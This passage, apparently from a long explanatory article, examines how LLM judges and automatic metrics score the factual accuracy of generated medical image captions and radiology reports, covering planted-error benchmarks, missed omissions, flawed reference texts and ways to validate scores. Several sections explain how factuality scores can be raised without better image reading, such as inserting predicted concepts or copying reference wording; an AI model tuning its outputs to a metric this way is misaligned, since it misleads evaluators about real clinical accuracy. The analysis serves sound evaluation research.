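The scores have trouble detecting uncertainty that a caption adds to a finding. If the reference text reports a definite effusion and the caption reports a possible one, a judge can reasonably infer the caption's claim from the reference. But a doctor might act on only the definite one.

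Faithfulness also misses omissions within a claim. "Pleural effusion" gets full credit against a reference of "small left pleural effusion" because the reference supports everything in the shorter claim. Generated CT reports often leave out such details. In a test by Corbière and colleagues, the report-writing model NV-Reason-CT gave only 13 of the 1,852 sizes in the reference texts for findings it had otherwise matched.

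### A test on 19,513 sentences

Huang and colleagues tested their judge, Jev, on 8,723 sentences with a planted error and 10,790 unchanged ones from the ReXErr data. Jev compared each sentence with the complete original report.

The main measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the same measure as the AUC in the cataract study. Here it is the chance that Jev gives a higher error probability to a randomly chosen wrong sentence than to a randomly chosen unchanged one, with ties counting as half. The last column shows how many of the wrong sentences Jev caught by giving them an error probability of at least 50%.

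| Planted error | Sentences | AUROC | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added medical device | 910 | 0.989 | 95% |
| Changed position of a device | 438 | 0.987 | 90% |
| Changed location | 950 | 0.984 | 89% |
| False negation | 1,398 | 0.977 | 92% |
| Changed severity | 849 | 0.975 | 85% |
| Changed measurement | 67 | 0.971 | 90% |
| False finding | 2,059 | 0.947 | 84% |
| Changed name of a device | 414 | 0.923 | 67% |
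| Word replaced by a homophone | 127 | 0.648 | 9% |
| Typo | 1,131 | 0.562 | 3% |
| Repetition | 380 | 0.485 | 0.3% |

Jev caught about 87% of the factual errors (the first eight rows). It did especially well on false negation, which BLEU and BERTScore failed to catch. A score of factual accuracy can reasonably ignore typos, although a few slips do change the meaning. For example, one planted homophone turned "no focal consolidation" into "know focal consolidation".

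The mix of errors in a test can change which judge scores higher. Jev beat a small open entailment classifier on factual errors, with an AUROC of 0.968 against 0.961. When Huang and colleagues included typos, homophones and repetitions, the classifier scored higher, at 0.897 against 0.890.

Jev would probably do worse on real captions than it did in this test. The unchanged sentences were copied exactly from the original report, so a program that only searched for identical text would do almost perfectly on every row except repetition. A real caption usually describes a correct finding in different words from the report, and this test doesn't measure whether a judge accepts the new wording.

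Errors were also unusually common, at 45% of the sentences. The published distribution of Jev's probabilities implies that it wrongly flagged at most about 4% of the unchanged sentences. If only 5 claims in 100 were wrong, Jev would catch about four of them but, even at this low rate, might raise nearly as many false alarms.

### Missing findings

ReXErr has no category for omissions, and a test that shows the judge one sentence at a time couldn't measure them. Bologna and colleagues tested omissions on whole passages from RaTE-Eval. They had GPT-4.1 either add one to three false findings to a reference text or remove one to three real ones. GPT-4.1 also checked whether each change was plausible and tried again if it wasn't. An expert who read 100 of the results found six implausible.

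All the judges found most of the false findings, but they all undercounted omissions when more than one finding was missing. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, Kendall's tau between the planted and counted errors was 0.87 to 0.91 for false findings and 0.74 to 0.75 for omissions, depending on the prompt. Omissions are possibly harder to count because the judge has to go through the reference text item by item to notice them, while it can check a false finding that appears in the caption. This might also help explain why judges undercount errors in reports with more than six, although they overcount when there are fewer.

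Omissions strongly affect how radiologists rate reports. Corbière and colleagues recalculated RadMatch's score on the chest X-ray report pairs in ReXVal using different subsets of the errors. Its tau with radiologists' error counts was 0.79 with every error included, 0.73 with only the missed findings and 0.50 with only the unsupported ones. RAGAS faithfulness considers only unsupported claims, so it leaves out the missed findings, which tracked the radiologists' counts more closely.

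A false negation is easier to catch than an omission of the same finding. If a caption includes the false claim "no pleural effusion", the judge can check that claim against the reference text, and the faithfulness score falls. If the caption omits the effusion, the score stays the same or rises, even though a reader could come away with the same wrong belief.

Broad negatives also cause errors. Huang and colleagues wrote 131 difficult claims, and Jev got all 22 direct negations right. But when a chest report contained "No acute osseous abnormality", Jev treated it as contradicting a fracture of the thigh bone, even though a chest X-ray doesn't show that bone. It also failed on a double negative, "no evidence to suggest the absence of" an effusion. Huang and colleagues corrected some of the labels for these claims after seeing Jev's answers, so the results are only a rough guide.

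### Wrong sides, severities and sizes

Jev caught 89% of changed locations in the ReXErr test, but that category includes swapped sides along with other changes of position. *CorBenchX* criticises ReXErr for not treating confused sides as a separate category. In the set of difficult claims, Jev got all 15 questions about sides right. That is encouraging, but 15 questions are too few to show how often it would miss a wrong side.

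Judges detect errors more reliably than they classify them. Huang and colleagues also ran Jev on 2,000 whole reports from ReXErr and examined how it divided its error score among categories. In reports with a planted location error, Jev assigned 47% of the score to "false finding" and only 34% to "wrong location". For severity errors, the shares were 49% and 30%. A study that reports a judge's error counts by type might therefore list many invented findings when the model had found real abnormalities but described them wrongly.

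Better prompts can reduce this problem. On the chest X-ray reports that Bologna and colleagues used, VERT's tau correlation with experts' counts of location errors was 48% higher than GREEN's.

Severity errors were slightly harder for Jev, which missed 15% of them. The result for measurements is less certain because ReXErr had only 67 examples. A metric also needs a rule for how large a difference in measurement matters. *ReEvalMed* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats changing a lung mass from 3 cm to 8 cm as significant, but changing a breathing tube's distance from 1 cm to 0.9 cm as harmless. RadMatch flags a size only if it differs by more than 20% and at least 2 mm, and its judge then decides whether the difference matters. RAGAS has no such rule, so its judge could mark the 0.9 cm claim as unsupported and give it the same score of 0 as the 8 cm mass.

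### Invented comparisons and changes in certainty

A model that has seen only one image has no basis for writing "unchanged", but there's no good figure for how often judges catch this error. Llama 3.1 labelled ReXErr's sentences about earlier scans as neutral, and Huang and colleagues left the neutral sentences out of their test. Bologna and colleagues planted only false and missing findings. On real reports, judges agreed with experts less well when counting the rarer types of error, which include comparison errors, than when counting false or missing findings.

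The experts aren't a very firm standard here either. Li and colleagues calculated how closely the six ReXVal radiologists agreed on each type of error. For significant invented comparisons, the average correlation between two radiologists was between 0.12 and 0.43, depending on how the generated reports had been selected. For false findings, it was between 0.32 and 0.55. Rare errors tend to give low correlations even when people agree about most reports, so these figures don't prove that the radiologists were careless, but they do make a judge's low agreement with them on invented comparisons hard to interpret.

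Certainty errors have received even less testing, though they may be common. Invented findings and certainty errors together made up most of the 1,582 errors that radiologists recorded in the CT reports from Corbière and colleagues. Jev correctly answered all 16 uncertainty questions in the set of difficult claims, but ReXErr has no category for added or lost uncertainty.

Unlike RAGAS, which applies one standard to all findings, RadMatch penalizes a hedge more heavily when the finding is dangerous. If the reference text has a critical finding, such as a tension pneumothorax, and the caption calls it "possible", RadMatch counts an error. For less serious findings, it can treat the same hedge as a minor difference and give partial credit.

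### Penalising harmless rewording

Judges can also find errors where there are none. *ReXamine-Global* (Banerjee, Saenz and colleagues, 2024), an early test of this, used 240 chest X-ray reports from hospitals in six countries. GPT-4 rewrote each report in a standard style, then changed a few lines to introduce errors. The researchers scored the faulty version against both the original report and the restyled one. The medical errors were the same in both comparisons, so the two scores should have matched.

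In all six countries, six of the seven metrics gave significantly better scores when the styles matched. The exception was a version of FineRadScore that used GPT-4 as the judge. Style still affected how well this version ranked reports. When the styles matched, its correlation with clinicians' error counts rose at five of the six hospitals (from 0.34 to 0.69 in Germany, for instance) and fell only in Saudi Arabia.

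Li and colleagues test the two sides of this problem separately. Their benchmark measures discrimination, the ability to recognise an error that could affect a patient's care, and robustness, the ability to accept a harmless difference such as "3-cm lesion" for "3-cm mass". It has 200 pairs of reports for each test, with 12 kinds of difference. In June 2026, Lu and colleagues used it to test newer judges, which had to list the differences in each pair and label each one as critical, significant or insignificant.

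| Judge or metric | Discrimination | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.5% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.0% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.5% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.5% | 8.0% |
| FineRadScore | 86.5% | 68.5% |
| CRIMSON | 75.0% | 80.5% |
| RadFact | 80.0% | 56.0% |
| GREEN | 53.5% | 41.5% |
| BERTScore | 24.0% | 24.0% |

Qwen3-8B came close to calling every difference significant, which would get a judge 100% for discrimination and 0% for robustness. GPT-5.1 missed almost no significant errors but passed fewer than half of the harmless pairs. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well on both measures.

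The metrics in the last five rows produce numerical scores, so Lu and colleagues had to choose a cut-off for each. They chose the cut-off that maximized the lower of the two percentages on the test pairs themselves, which makes these metrics look better than they are. Even so, BERTScore was right only 24% of the time on each test, which fits its poor result in the rewriting test by Zhao and colleagues.

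Using one prompt to find the differences and another to judge their importance didn't reliably help. GPT-5.1's robustness rose from 42.5% to 69.5% with little loss of discrimination, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's robustness fell from 84.0% to 51.0%.

Some of the apparent false alarms are debatable. The benchmark gives changing "A possible infiltrate is suggested" to "An infiltrate is likely present" as an example of a harmless change, but a clinician could reasonably disagree. The scoring rule counts a pair as harmless if the judge lists at least one insignificant difference and no serious ones, but it doesn't cover a judge that lists no differences. A judge that rightly ignored a change of wording might therefore lose points.

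Short captions may cause fewer false alarms. Lu and colleagues built a smaller test of 50 pairs from another collection, whose reports are simpler and use shorter sentences. Claude Sonnet 4.5, RadFact and FineRadScore got every pair right.

None of these tests included RAGAS, but its judge also has to decide whether two wordings mean the same thing. If it rejects some correct paraphrases, a captioning model can raise its score by copying the wording of the reference texts. This may have contributed to MedGemma's gains after fine-tuning.

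### One missed pneumothorax among ten correct claims

Even a judge that classifies every claim correctly can produce a misleading score. Suppose a reference text has 11 claims. Ten are unimportant, such as the view and the normal appearance of the bones, and the other is "large left pneumothorax". A caption that contains the ten unimportant claims but leaves out the pneumothorax has a faithfulness of 10/10, or 1. The claim part of its correctness score is 10/(10 + 0.5), or about 0.95. A caption that includes the pneumothorax and leaves out only the view gets the same scores.

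Li and colleagues argue that a good metric should be monotonic, meaning that its score keeps falling as errors become more serious. RAGAS isn't monotonic, because it weights all claims equally.

Averaging scores over many images makes dangerous errors even harder to see. Suppose two models caption 100 chest X-rays, each with a reference text of 11 claims, and five of the patients have a pneumothorax. Model X omits the pneumothorax in all five cases and makes no other mistakes. Model Y reports all five but leaves out the view in 20 captions.

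| | Model X: misses every pneumothorax | Model Y: leaves out the view 20 times |
|---|---|---|
| Mean faithfulness | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mean claim F1 | 0.998 | 0.990 |

Model X gets the higher score. It would still lead with 0.995 if it had written "no pneumothorax" in the five captions, even though each denial counts as both a false claim and a missing one. A reader who saw only the averages would choose the model that missed the pneumothorax in every patient who needed urgent treatment.

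### Does weighting by significance solve this?

Metrics that account for clinical significance would rank these two models correctly. If the pneumothorax is the only abnormal finding in each of the five cases, CRIMSON gives model X's captions for those cases a score of 0, so model X's mean is 0.95 and model Y's is 1. RadMatch counts five significant errors for model X and none for model Y.

But these averages can still look reassuring, because model X would have only 0.05 significant errors per image, the same as a model that missed five small nodules. RadMatch can also report recall for critical and urgent findings alone. If the five pneumothoraces were the only such findings, model X's recall would be 0, which is much harder to overlook than the average.

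Some evidence also suggests that significance ratings help on real text. On the CT reports from Corbière and colleagues, RadMatch's count of significant errors agreed with radiologists' counts of significant errors at a tau of 0.45, compared with 0.38 for its count of all errors and 0.35 for CRIMSON's score. But RadMatch's count of all errors predicted the radiologists' total better than its count of significant errors did (0.53 versus 0.40), so the benefit depends on which errors a study is meant to measure. Huang and colleagues saw no clear gain from weighting Jev's score by significance.

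The discrimination and robustness results are also mixed. CRIMSON and FineRadScore, which grade the severity of errors, had better averages across the two tests than RadFact, which doesn't. But GREEN, which also separates significant errors from insignificant ones, did worse than RadFact on both tests. The metrics used different judge models, so the scoring method may not be the main reason for these differences.

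Radiologists disagree about which errors are significant. When two radiologists read the same CT report, their error counts correlated with a tau of 0.69 for all errors but only 0.40 for significant ones. RadMatch's 0.45 is therefore about as high a score as this test can meaningfully show, and a different group of radiologists might have judged different errors to be significant.

RadMatch tends to be too strict. Three radiologists reviewed its decisions on reports, most of them written by AI models, from 60 CT and X-ray examinations. Of the 100 errors RadMatch labeled significant, the radiologists agreed with 75 and downgraded 25, mostly to insignificant. They upgraded only ten errors to significant. Strictness is safer when the aim is to catch a missed pneumothorax, but about a quarter of the "significant errors" in a published total may not be significant to a radiologist.

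## What can a judge know without seeing the image?

A judge that compares two texts can be no more accurate about the image than the reference text. Many reference texts were originally written for another purpose. ImageCLEFmedical, a yearly competition in captioning medical images, takes its images and captions from published medical articles. *Overview of ImageCLEFmedical 2025* (Damm, Pakull and colleagues, 2025) shows a sample caption for a single chest CT image. The caption describes a "SMARCA4-deficient" tumour that has damaged the ribs. It also says that the patient has had treatment, that a thickening of the pleura (the lining around the lungs) has disappeared, and that a pleural effusion has shrunk.

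Much of this isn't in the image. "SMARCA4-deficient" means that the tumour cells lack a certain protein, which pathologists find out by testing tissue. The treatment comes from the patient's history, and showing that an effusion has shrunk requires an earlier scan. A model that receives only this image could reasonably report a tumour, damaged ribs and an effusion. If it added that the effusion had shrunk, that would be a guess, but a text-only judge would reward it.

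### How a flawed reference text changes the score

Suppose an image supports exactly five claims, and a generated caption makes all five and no others. The table shows how this perfect caption scores against different reference texts. Precision here equals RAGAS faithfulness if the study also uses the reference text as the context.

| Reference text | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the same five claims | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
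| Leaves out two of the five | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Adds two claims that the image can't show | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Gets one of the five wrong | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Has all of these faults | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

When the reference text leaves out true findings, a caption that includes them appears to contain fabrications. This penalizes thorough models much more than terse ones, so brief references can reverse the ranking of two models as well as lower both scores.

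Claims that the image can't show have the opposite effect. They lower the score of a caption that covers everything visible, and they reward guessing. If the caption in the third row also guessed the two extra claims correctly, its F1 would rise from 0.83 to 1. A model trained on captions from the same journals has a fair chance of guessing correctly, because it has learned what authors tend to write about such images.

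When the reference text contains a mistake, such as naming the wrong side of the body, a correct caption loses points both for making an unsupported claim and for omitting the reference's false one. A caption that repeats the mistake gets full marks, as MedGemma's captions could when they shared GPT-5's errors.

*Beyond Report Imitation* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of how common invisible claims are in ultrasound reports. An ultrasound examiner watches a live picture, but the hospital stores only a few still images. A radiologist checked points from the original reports against the stored images alone and found no support for 25.2% of the points that could be scored, even though the reports may have been entirely correct about the patients. The share is probably lower for X-ray reports, since the radiologist who wrote the report and the model usually see the same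 images. It could be higher for captions from journal articles, whose authors know the whole case.

### How ImageCLEFmedical scores factuality

The 2025 competition had 19,267 test images, each with one reference caption. The organisers gave every entry a relevance score and a factuality score, and ranked the entries by the mean of the two.

Relevance is the average of four measures. Three of them, BERTScore, ROUGE-1 and BLEURT, compare the generated caption with the reference caption. Before computing these, the organisers replace every number with the word "number", so "3 cm mass" and "8 cm mass" become identical. Only the fourth measure uses the image. MedImageInsight, a model trained on medical images and text, embeds the image and the generated caption, and the score reflects how similar the two embeddings are.

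Factuality is the average of two measures, neither of which uses an LLM judge. The first is UMLS Concept F1. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) is a large catalogue that gives each medical concept a code, so different names for one disease can share a code. A program called MedCAT finds the concepts in both captions, and the score is the F1 of the two sets.

Suppose MedCAT finds five concepts in a reference caption: CT, tumour, rib, pleural thickening and pleural effusion. The generated caption "Chest CT showing a pleural effusion" has three concepts, two of which match. F1 is 2/(2 + 0.5 × (1 + 3)), or 0.5.

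A set of concepts doesn't record how the caption used them. The organisers describe no step for handling negation, and without one, "Chest CT showing no pleural effusion" would also score 0.5. With the competition's sample caption as the reference, a model could even gain credit for wrongly reporting pleural thickening, because the caption mentions the thickening to say that it has disappeared.

The second measure is AlignScore, which uses a fairly small language model trained to estimate how well one text supports another. It divides long texts into parts, checks how well the reference caption supports each claim in the generated one, and averages the results. It therefore closely resembles RAGAS faithfulness, and neither measure penalises omissions.

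### Low scores with more than one explanation

All the 2025 factuality scores were low. The table shows the top two teams, the last-placed team, and Llama 4 Scout, a general vision-language model from Meta that the organisers ran without training it on the competition's captions.

| | Image–text similarity | Concept F1 | AlignScore | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMUTeam (first) | 0.927 | 0.182 | 0.138 | 0.160 |
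| DS4DH (second) | 0.902 | 0.168 | 0.142 | 0.155 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.936 | 0.130 | 0.096 | 0.113 |
| CS_Morgan (eighth) | 0.570 | 0.074 | 0.109 | 0.092 |

UMUTeam won by fine-tuning BLIP, an older and much smaller model than Llama 4 Scout. Llama's captions were slightly closer to the images in embedding similarity, but their factuality score was 29% lower than UMUTeam's (0.1128 against 0.1596).

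One explanation is that Llama recognised the type of image and the body part but got the details wrong. A caption can have a high embedding similarity even if it puts a tumour on the wrong side. Another explanation is that Llama's captions were often true but mentioned different things from the articles' authors. UMUTeam's model had seen thousands of these captions in training and could learn what authors usually mention. The scores can't distinguish between the two explanations. They are also rather erratic, since CS_Morgan beat Llama on AlignScore despite doing far worse on the other two measures.

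A factuality score of 0.16 doesn't mean that 84% of the content was false. Damm and colleagues warn that using the original caption as the only reference may limit how well these scores assess other medically plausible captions.

They also had a radiologist rate two teams' captions for 16 images. The teams averaged 2.7 and 2.4 for clinical appropriateness on a scale from 1 to 5, while their factuality scores on the full test set were 0.138 and 0.117. So the captions were mediocre, but probably not as bad as the automatic scores suggest. The clinical criterion was lenient, though, because a caption could do well by being plausible rather than correct.

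### What happened when scores rose in 2026

*DS@GT ARC at ImageCLEFmedical 2026* (Wang, Zhang and Mehta, 2026) reports that the next year's overall winner had a factuality score of 0.172. Their own team came third overall but had the highest factuality score, 0.178. These are small gains over the 2025 score of 0.160, which was measured on a different set of test images.

They also tried to raise factuality directly by adding predicted concepts to the captioning prompt. Separate image classifiers first predicted roughly two concepts per image. The captioning model then received the image with a line such as "Modality: CT scan. Anatomy: chest imaging. Findings: pneumonia." The table shows the results on validation images.

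| Captioning model | Factuality without concepts | Factuality with concepts | Relevance without concepts | Relevance with concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 0.115 | 0.162 | 0.461 | 0.469 |
| LLaVA-Med | 0.126 | 0.150 | 0.515 | 0.511 |
| BLIP | 0.167 | 0.188 | 0.533 | 0.507 |

Factuality rose for all three models, by 41% for InstructBLIP. Some of this improvement may be real, because the classifiers also take the image as input and can supply a finding that the captioning model missed.

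But the method also suits the factuality score, because both depend on MedCAT. In the 2025 data, the organisers used MedCAT to extract the concepts that classifiers had to predict, and half of the factuality score also comes from MedCAT. A classifier trained on such data learns which terms MedCAT is likely to find in an author's caption, and those terms then go into the prompt. In the earlier example, adding "tumour" to the caption would raise Concept F1 from 0.5 to 0.67, even if the caption put the tumour in the wrong place. Wang and colleagues report only the average of the two factuality measures for these comparisons, so it isn't clear whether AlignScore rose as well.

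For BLIP, the team generated two captions per image, one with inserted concepts and one without. A rule chose the first if it contained more of the predicted concepts and the second if they tied. This rule counts terms without checking whether the caption uses them correctly, but the captions it chose scored 0.178 for factuality on the test set, almost the same as the team's best entry.

Another way to raise the score is to train a model to write captions that resemble the reference captions more closely. Kim, Shin and Lim (2026), in *Clinically Structured Surrogate Rewards for Post-SFT Medical Image Captioning*, did this with three models that they had already fine-tuned. Each model wrote several captions per image, and further training favoured the ones that did best on four comparisons with the reference caption:

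- similar meaning, measured with word embeddings in the manner of BERTScore;
- shared words and word pairs;
- similarity to the same images in the training set;
- matching findings, including whether each is present or absent and how it relates to the anatomy.

Factuality rose for all three models on both versions of the task, by 5.8% on average. The best score on the ordinary version was 0.201, higher than any entry on the 2026 leaderboard.

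However, matching findings may have contributed little to this. On validation images, training with the first comparison alone gave a factuality score of 0.186, against 0.183 with all four. Each figure comes from one training run, so the difference means little, but the simpler reward did at least as well. Across captions, improvement in matched findings was also only weakly correlated with improvement in factuality (0.13). Kim and colleagues state that their rewards don't verify whether a caption is correct about the image.

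The second version of the task, the Synthetical track, gives the clearest sign of how much the reference captions matter. Before the further training, the three models had factuality scores of 0.18 to 0.19 on the ordinary track and 0.43 to 0.44 on the Synthetical track. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the models separately for each track. They don't explain how the organisers made the synthetic captions, but the name suggests that a model wrote them.

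The two tracks have almost the same number of images, so they probably use much the same collection. If so, scores must have more than doubled on the synthetic track because its reference captions are easier to match, not because the models became that much better at reading images. The synthetic captions may keep to what the image shows, which would mean the ordinary scores were unfairly low. They may also repeat stock phrases that a model can learn without relying much on the image, and the higher scores would then be too generous.

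### Giving the judge the image

If the reference text is the problem, the obvious remedy is to show the judge the image. Dawidowicz and colleagues, whose edited reports exposed the weaknesses of BLEU, made an early attempt in 2024 with VLScore. It uses the X-ray when comparing a generated report with the radiologist's, but it still needs the radiologist's report.

RAGAS's multimodal faithfulness metric can run without an image. The judge scores the whole answer 0 or 1, without first splitting it into claims. In RAGAS's example, the answer "Cats are cute" scores 0 against a photograph of a Tesla Model X. Telling a left-sided effusion from a right-sided one is much harder than catching that mismatch.

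The documentation's example of a faithful answer describes the car as an electric SUV made by Tesla. A photograph doesn't directly show that a car is electric, so the judge has to recognise the car model and use outside knowledge of what powers it. A judge that reasons the same way about a scan might accept a diagnosis because it is common in such patients.

A single verdict also penalises long captions. Suppose each claim has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, and the judge makes no mistakes. Captions with three claims would score 1 about 73% of the time, and captions with ten about 35%. A researcher could avoid this by submitting each claim as a separate answer and averaging the verdicts, which would give a score like ordinary faithfulness with the image as the context.

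All of this assumes the judge can read the image. Yim and colleagues tested two judges on answers to patients' questions about skin conditions and wounds, giving them first doctors' reference answers and then the patients' photographs instead. The table shows Kendall's tau between the judges' scores and the doctors' overall ratings of the English answers.

| Judge and material | Skin | Wounds |
|---|---|---|
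| GPT-4o, one reference answer | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o, photographs and no reference answer | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, one reference answer | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, photographs and no reference answer | 0.12 | 0.18 |

Agreement fell in every case, most of all for skin. The photographs were a poor substitute for a doctor's answer, but they may still have helped. The experiment could not show whether they did, because it replaced the reference answers with photographs and never tested judges that had neither. The answers also contained advice on treatment, much of which a photograph could not confirm.

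### An X-ray, a generated caption or a radiologist's report?

*Symbal* includes a more direct comparison for chest X-rays. Its method looks for mistakes a captioning model repeats on a certain kind of image, such as reporting an enlarged heart whenever the X-ray shows a pacemaker. It groups similar sentences from thousands of captions, has a judge check each sentence, and selects the group whose sentences fail most often. A language model then names what the sentences in that group have in common.

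To test this, the researchers planted one such mistake in each of 60 sets of chest X-ray reports. The table shows how often the planted mistake was among the system's top five answers. The judge was MedGemma 27B, a larger version of the model that Lee and colleagues fine-tuned, and only its input changed.

| What the judge received with each sentence | Planted mistake found |
|---|---|
| The X-ray | 48% |
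| A caption of the X-ray by MAIRA-2 | 75% |
| The radiologist's report | 95% |
| The X-ray and the radiologist's report | 90% |

The judge, MedGemma, did worse when given the X-ray than when given MAIRA-2's caption of the same X-ray. MAIRA-2 specialises in chest X-rays, so its caption was apparently a better guide than MedGemma's own interpretation of the image. Adding the X-ray to the radiologist's report didn't help either, although the difference between 95% and 90% is only three sets and could be due to chance.

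The test made the radiologist's report look especially useful because, apart from the planted sentences, the texts under test came from that report. Any sentence without a match in it was probably the planted one, whereas a real caption would differ from the report in many harmless ways. The percentages also measure the success of the whole system, which averages over many images, so a judge can be wrong about many individual sentences and still expose the planted mistake.

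The result was reversed for everyday photographs. Qwen2.5-VL 72B, a general model, judged 360 sets of captions. It found the planted mistake in 94% of the sets when it had only the photograph, and in 83% when it also had a reference caption.

The researchers think the reference captions contained too little information. The judge was also prompted to assume that the reference caption was correct, which may have led it to reject true statements missing from the caption. A reference text seems to help when the judge reads the images poorly, but to mislead it when it reads them well and the text is sparse.

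On the available evidence, medical images still belong to the first case. In Wang and Li's test, the software flagged errors in almost a third of GPT-5.1's answers about single findings, and a judge that checks single claims has to answer the same kind of question. Wang and colleagues also cite a study in which vision-language models often couldn't tell left from right in medical images, which a judge would need to do to catch caption A's misplaced effusion. Newer models may read images better in general, but not necessarily small details like these.

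### When the judge and the captioning model make the same mistakes

The kind of mistake a judge makes can matter more than the number. Suppose a model's captions contain 100 claims, 80 of them true, and two judges check them against the images. Each judge is right about 80% of the claims.

The first judge makes its mistakes at random. It accepts 64 of the 80 true claims and 4 of the 20 false ones, so the captions score 0.68, which is too low. The second judge makes the same mistakes as the captioning model, so it accepts every claim, true or false, and the captions score 1.00. Both judges are 80% accurate, so their accuracy alone wouldn't show a researcher that the second can't detect any of the errors.

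Two models may plausibly make the same mistakes because they learn from similar data. Patients with pacemakers often have enlarged hearts, so both models can learn to expect the second from the first. *Symbal* notes that such mistakes are hard to detect because they seem so likely. MedGemma may have accepted some of the planted claims for that reason. But *Symbal* used deliberately inserted mistakes, so its test can't distinguish a habit the models share from a general difficulty in reading X-rays.

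The risk also affects judges that read a generated caption instead of the image. MAIRA-2's captions were useful in the *Symbal* test because MAIRA-2 hadn't written the sentences being checked. If a study used them to check MAIRA-2's own reports, the judge would accept nearly everything, including the errors.

### Scoring only what the image can show

In the ultrasound study, Yang and colleagues use the images to clean up the reference text before scoring, rather than showing them to the judge. They split each original report into single points. Two AI models check every point against the two stored images and label it as visible, partly visible, unsupported or excluded from scoring, and a third model settles disagreements. An LLM judge then compares the text of the generated report with the points that had visual support.

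The labelling is the weak point. A radiologist checked 301 of the points without seeing the labels. When both sets of answers were reduced to "supported" or "unsupported", the labels matched the radiologist's answers 78.9% of the time. But if about a quarter of those points were unsupported, as in the original reports generally, calling every point supported would have matched about 75% of the time. The cleaned reference texts must therefore still contain some claims that the image doesn't show and omit some visible findings.

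The scoring formula has three parts, each from 0 to 100, where 100 means no errors of that kind:

score = 0.40 × omissions + 0.35 × wrong statements + 0.25 × unsupported additions

Important findings count for more in the score. Suppose the cleaned reference has a breast nodule with a weight of 3 and its clear boundary with a weight of 2. A generated report mentions the nodule, leaves out the boundary, and adds that the lymph nodes are normal, which the images don't show. The report misses 2/5 of the weight, so it gets 60 for omissions. It gets 100 for wrong statements because it has none. If the addition is of the least serious kind, it counts as a third of an error. The report makes two statements, so it gets 100 × (1 − 1/6), or about 83, for additions. These three scores are weighted 40%, 35% and 25%, which gives a total of 24 + 35 + 21, or about 80.

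An empty report would score 60 under this formula, because it gets 0 for omissions but 100 for each of the other two parts. The four outside models that Yang and colleagues tested scored lower, between 49 and 55, while their own model, CAMEO, scored 74. The total is therefore hard to interpret without the three separate parts, which the paper reports. On omissions, CAMEO scored 56 and the others scored 22 to 29.

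CAMEO also had an advantage because Yang and colleagues had trained it on reference texts cleaned the same way as those in the test. To address this, they had a radiologist rate reports on 30 patients using only the images, without knowing which model wrote each report. On a scale from 1 to 5, CAMEO averaged 3.6, a version trained on the original reports averaged 2.7, and two outside models averaged 1.9 and 1.7. This suggests the gain wasn't just a result of the scoring method, though the evidence is one radiologist's opinion. Cleaning the training texts alone raised the automatic score from 61.3 to 63.0, and most of the remaining gain came from teaching the model to combine evidence from the two images.

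This approach deals with claims that the image can't show, but it does much less to fix other faults in a reference text. It starts from the original report, so it can't add a visible finding that the radiologist left out. A model that correctly mentions that finding may therefore lose marks for an unsupported addition. An error in the original report also remains in the reference text if the AI models that check it make the same mistake.

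## How can a study validate and correct its scores?

In the ultrasound study, a radiologist checked 301 of the AI models' labels. Many studies of medical language models report less validation than that. Zhao, Miao and colleagues reviewed 157 health care studies of systems that retrieve documents, all from January 2024 to May 2026, in *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*. Only 41 studies tested whether the output was faithful to the retrieved evidence, and 22 of those checked individual claims, sentences or citations. An LLM judge was used in 41 studies (not necessarily the same ones), and 15 of those reported any measure against judge bias. People rated the output in 94 studies, but only 26 of these reported how well the raters agreed.

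Only six of the 157 studies involved medical imaging, so the figures are at best a rough guide to captioning. The review also defines faithfulness narrowly and doesn't count a study as measuring it if the study compared answers only with an outside reference. Some of the other 116 studies may therefore have tested accuracy in another way.

### Preparing the check

A study should choose the judge before scoring anything and keep it unchanged, because a company's update could change the scores partway through. It should report the exact model version, the prompts, the settings and any embedding model. Researchers should also split each caption into claims once and store them, so that the clinicians and the judge assess the same claims.

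It's normal to improve a judge's prompt after seeing where the judge disagrees with people, but this needs a separate set of captions from the one used to measure the judge's accuracy. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns that even informal changes, such as rewording an instruction after reading a few disagreements, fit the judge to the labelled sample. The judge then looks more accurate on that sample than it will be on the remaining captions.

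The next step is to draw images at random and have clinicians label the claims in every model's caption of those images. The clinicians shouldn't know which model generated a caption or see the judge's verdicts.

Checking the claims against the reference text tests only the judge, while checking them against the image also reveals faults in the reference text. In the MedGemma study, for example, eye doctors could have checked a random sample of claims against the retinal photographs.

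Clinicians should also list the findings that a caption leaves out and any claims that the judge distorted when it split the caption. The study should report recall separately so that readers can see omissions. It should also check the judge's accuracy on omissions separately, because judges count them less reliably than false findings.

A random sample will contain few examples of any one type of error. If 46 of 200 claims are unsupported, perhaps two or three of them name the wrong side of the body. Researchers can get more examples by planting known errors, such as 50 swapped sides and 50 missing findings. They can also add 50 harmless rewordings to measure false alarms.

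Finally, the study should publish each claim with the judge's verdict and the clinicians' label. Other researchers could then give claims about a pneumothorax more weight than claims about the imaging view, or test another judge on the same claims. If the texts are confidential, releasing the rest of the data is still useful. Brabant couldn't publish the telecoms company's questions but shared the raw scores and the analysis code.

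### Correcting the share of supported claims

The clinicians' labels give two measures of the judge's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of supported claims that the judge accepts. Specificity is the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. If the true share of supported claims is T, the share that the judge accepts, q, will on average be

q = sensitivity × T + (1 − specificity) × (1 − T)

The first part is the supported claims that the judge rightly accepts, and the second is the unsupported ones that get past it. Solving for T gives

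T = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it for LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). Here q pools all the claims in the test set, so long captions count for more than they do in the mean RAGAS score, which weights every caption equally.

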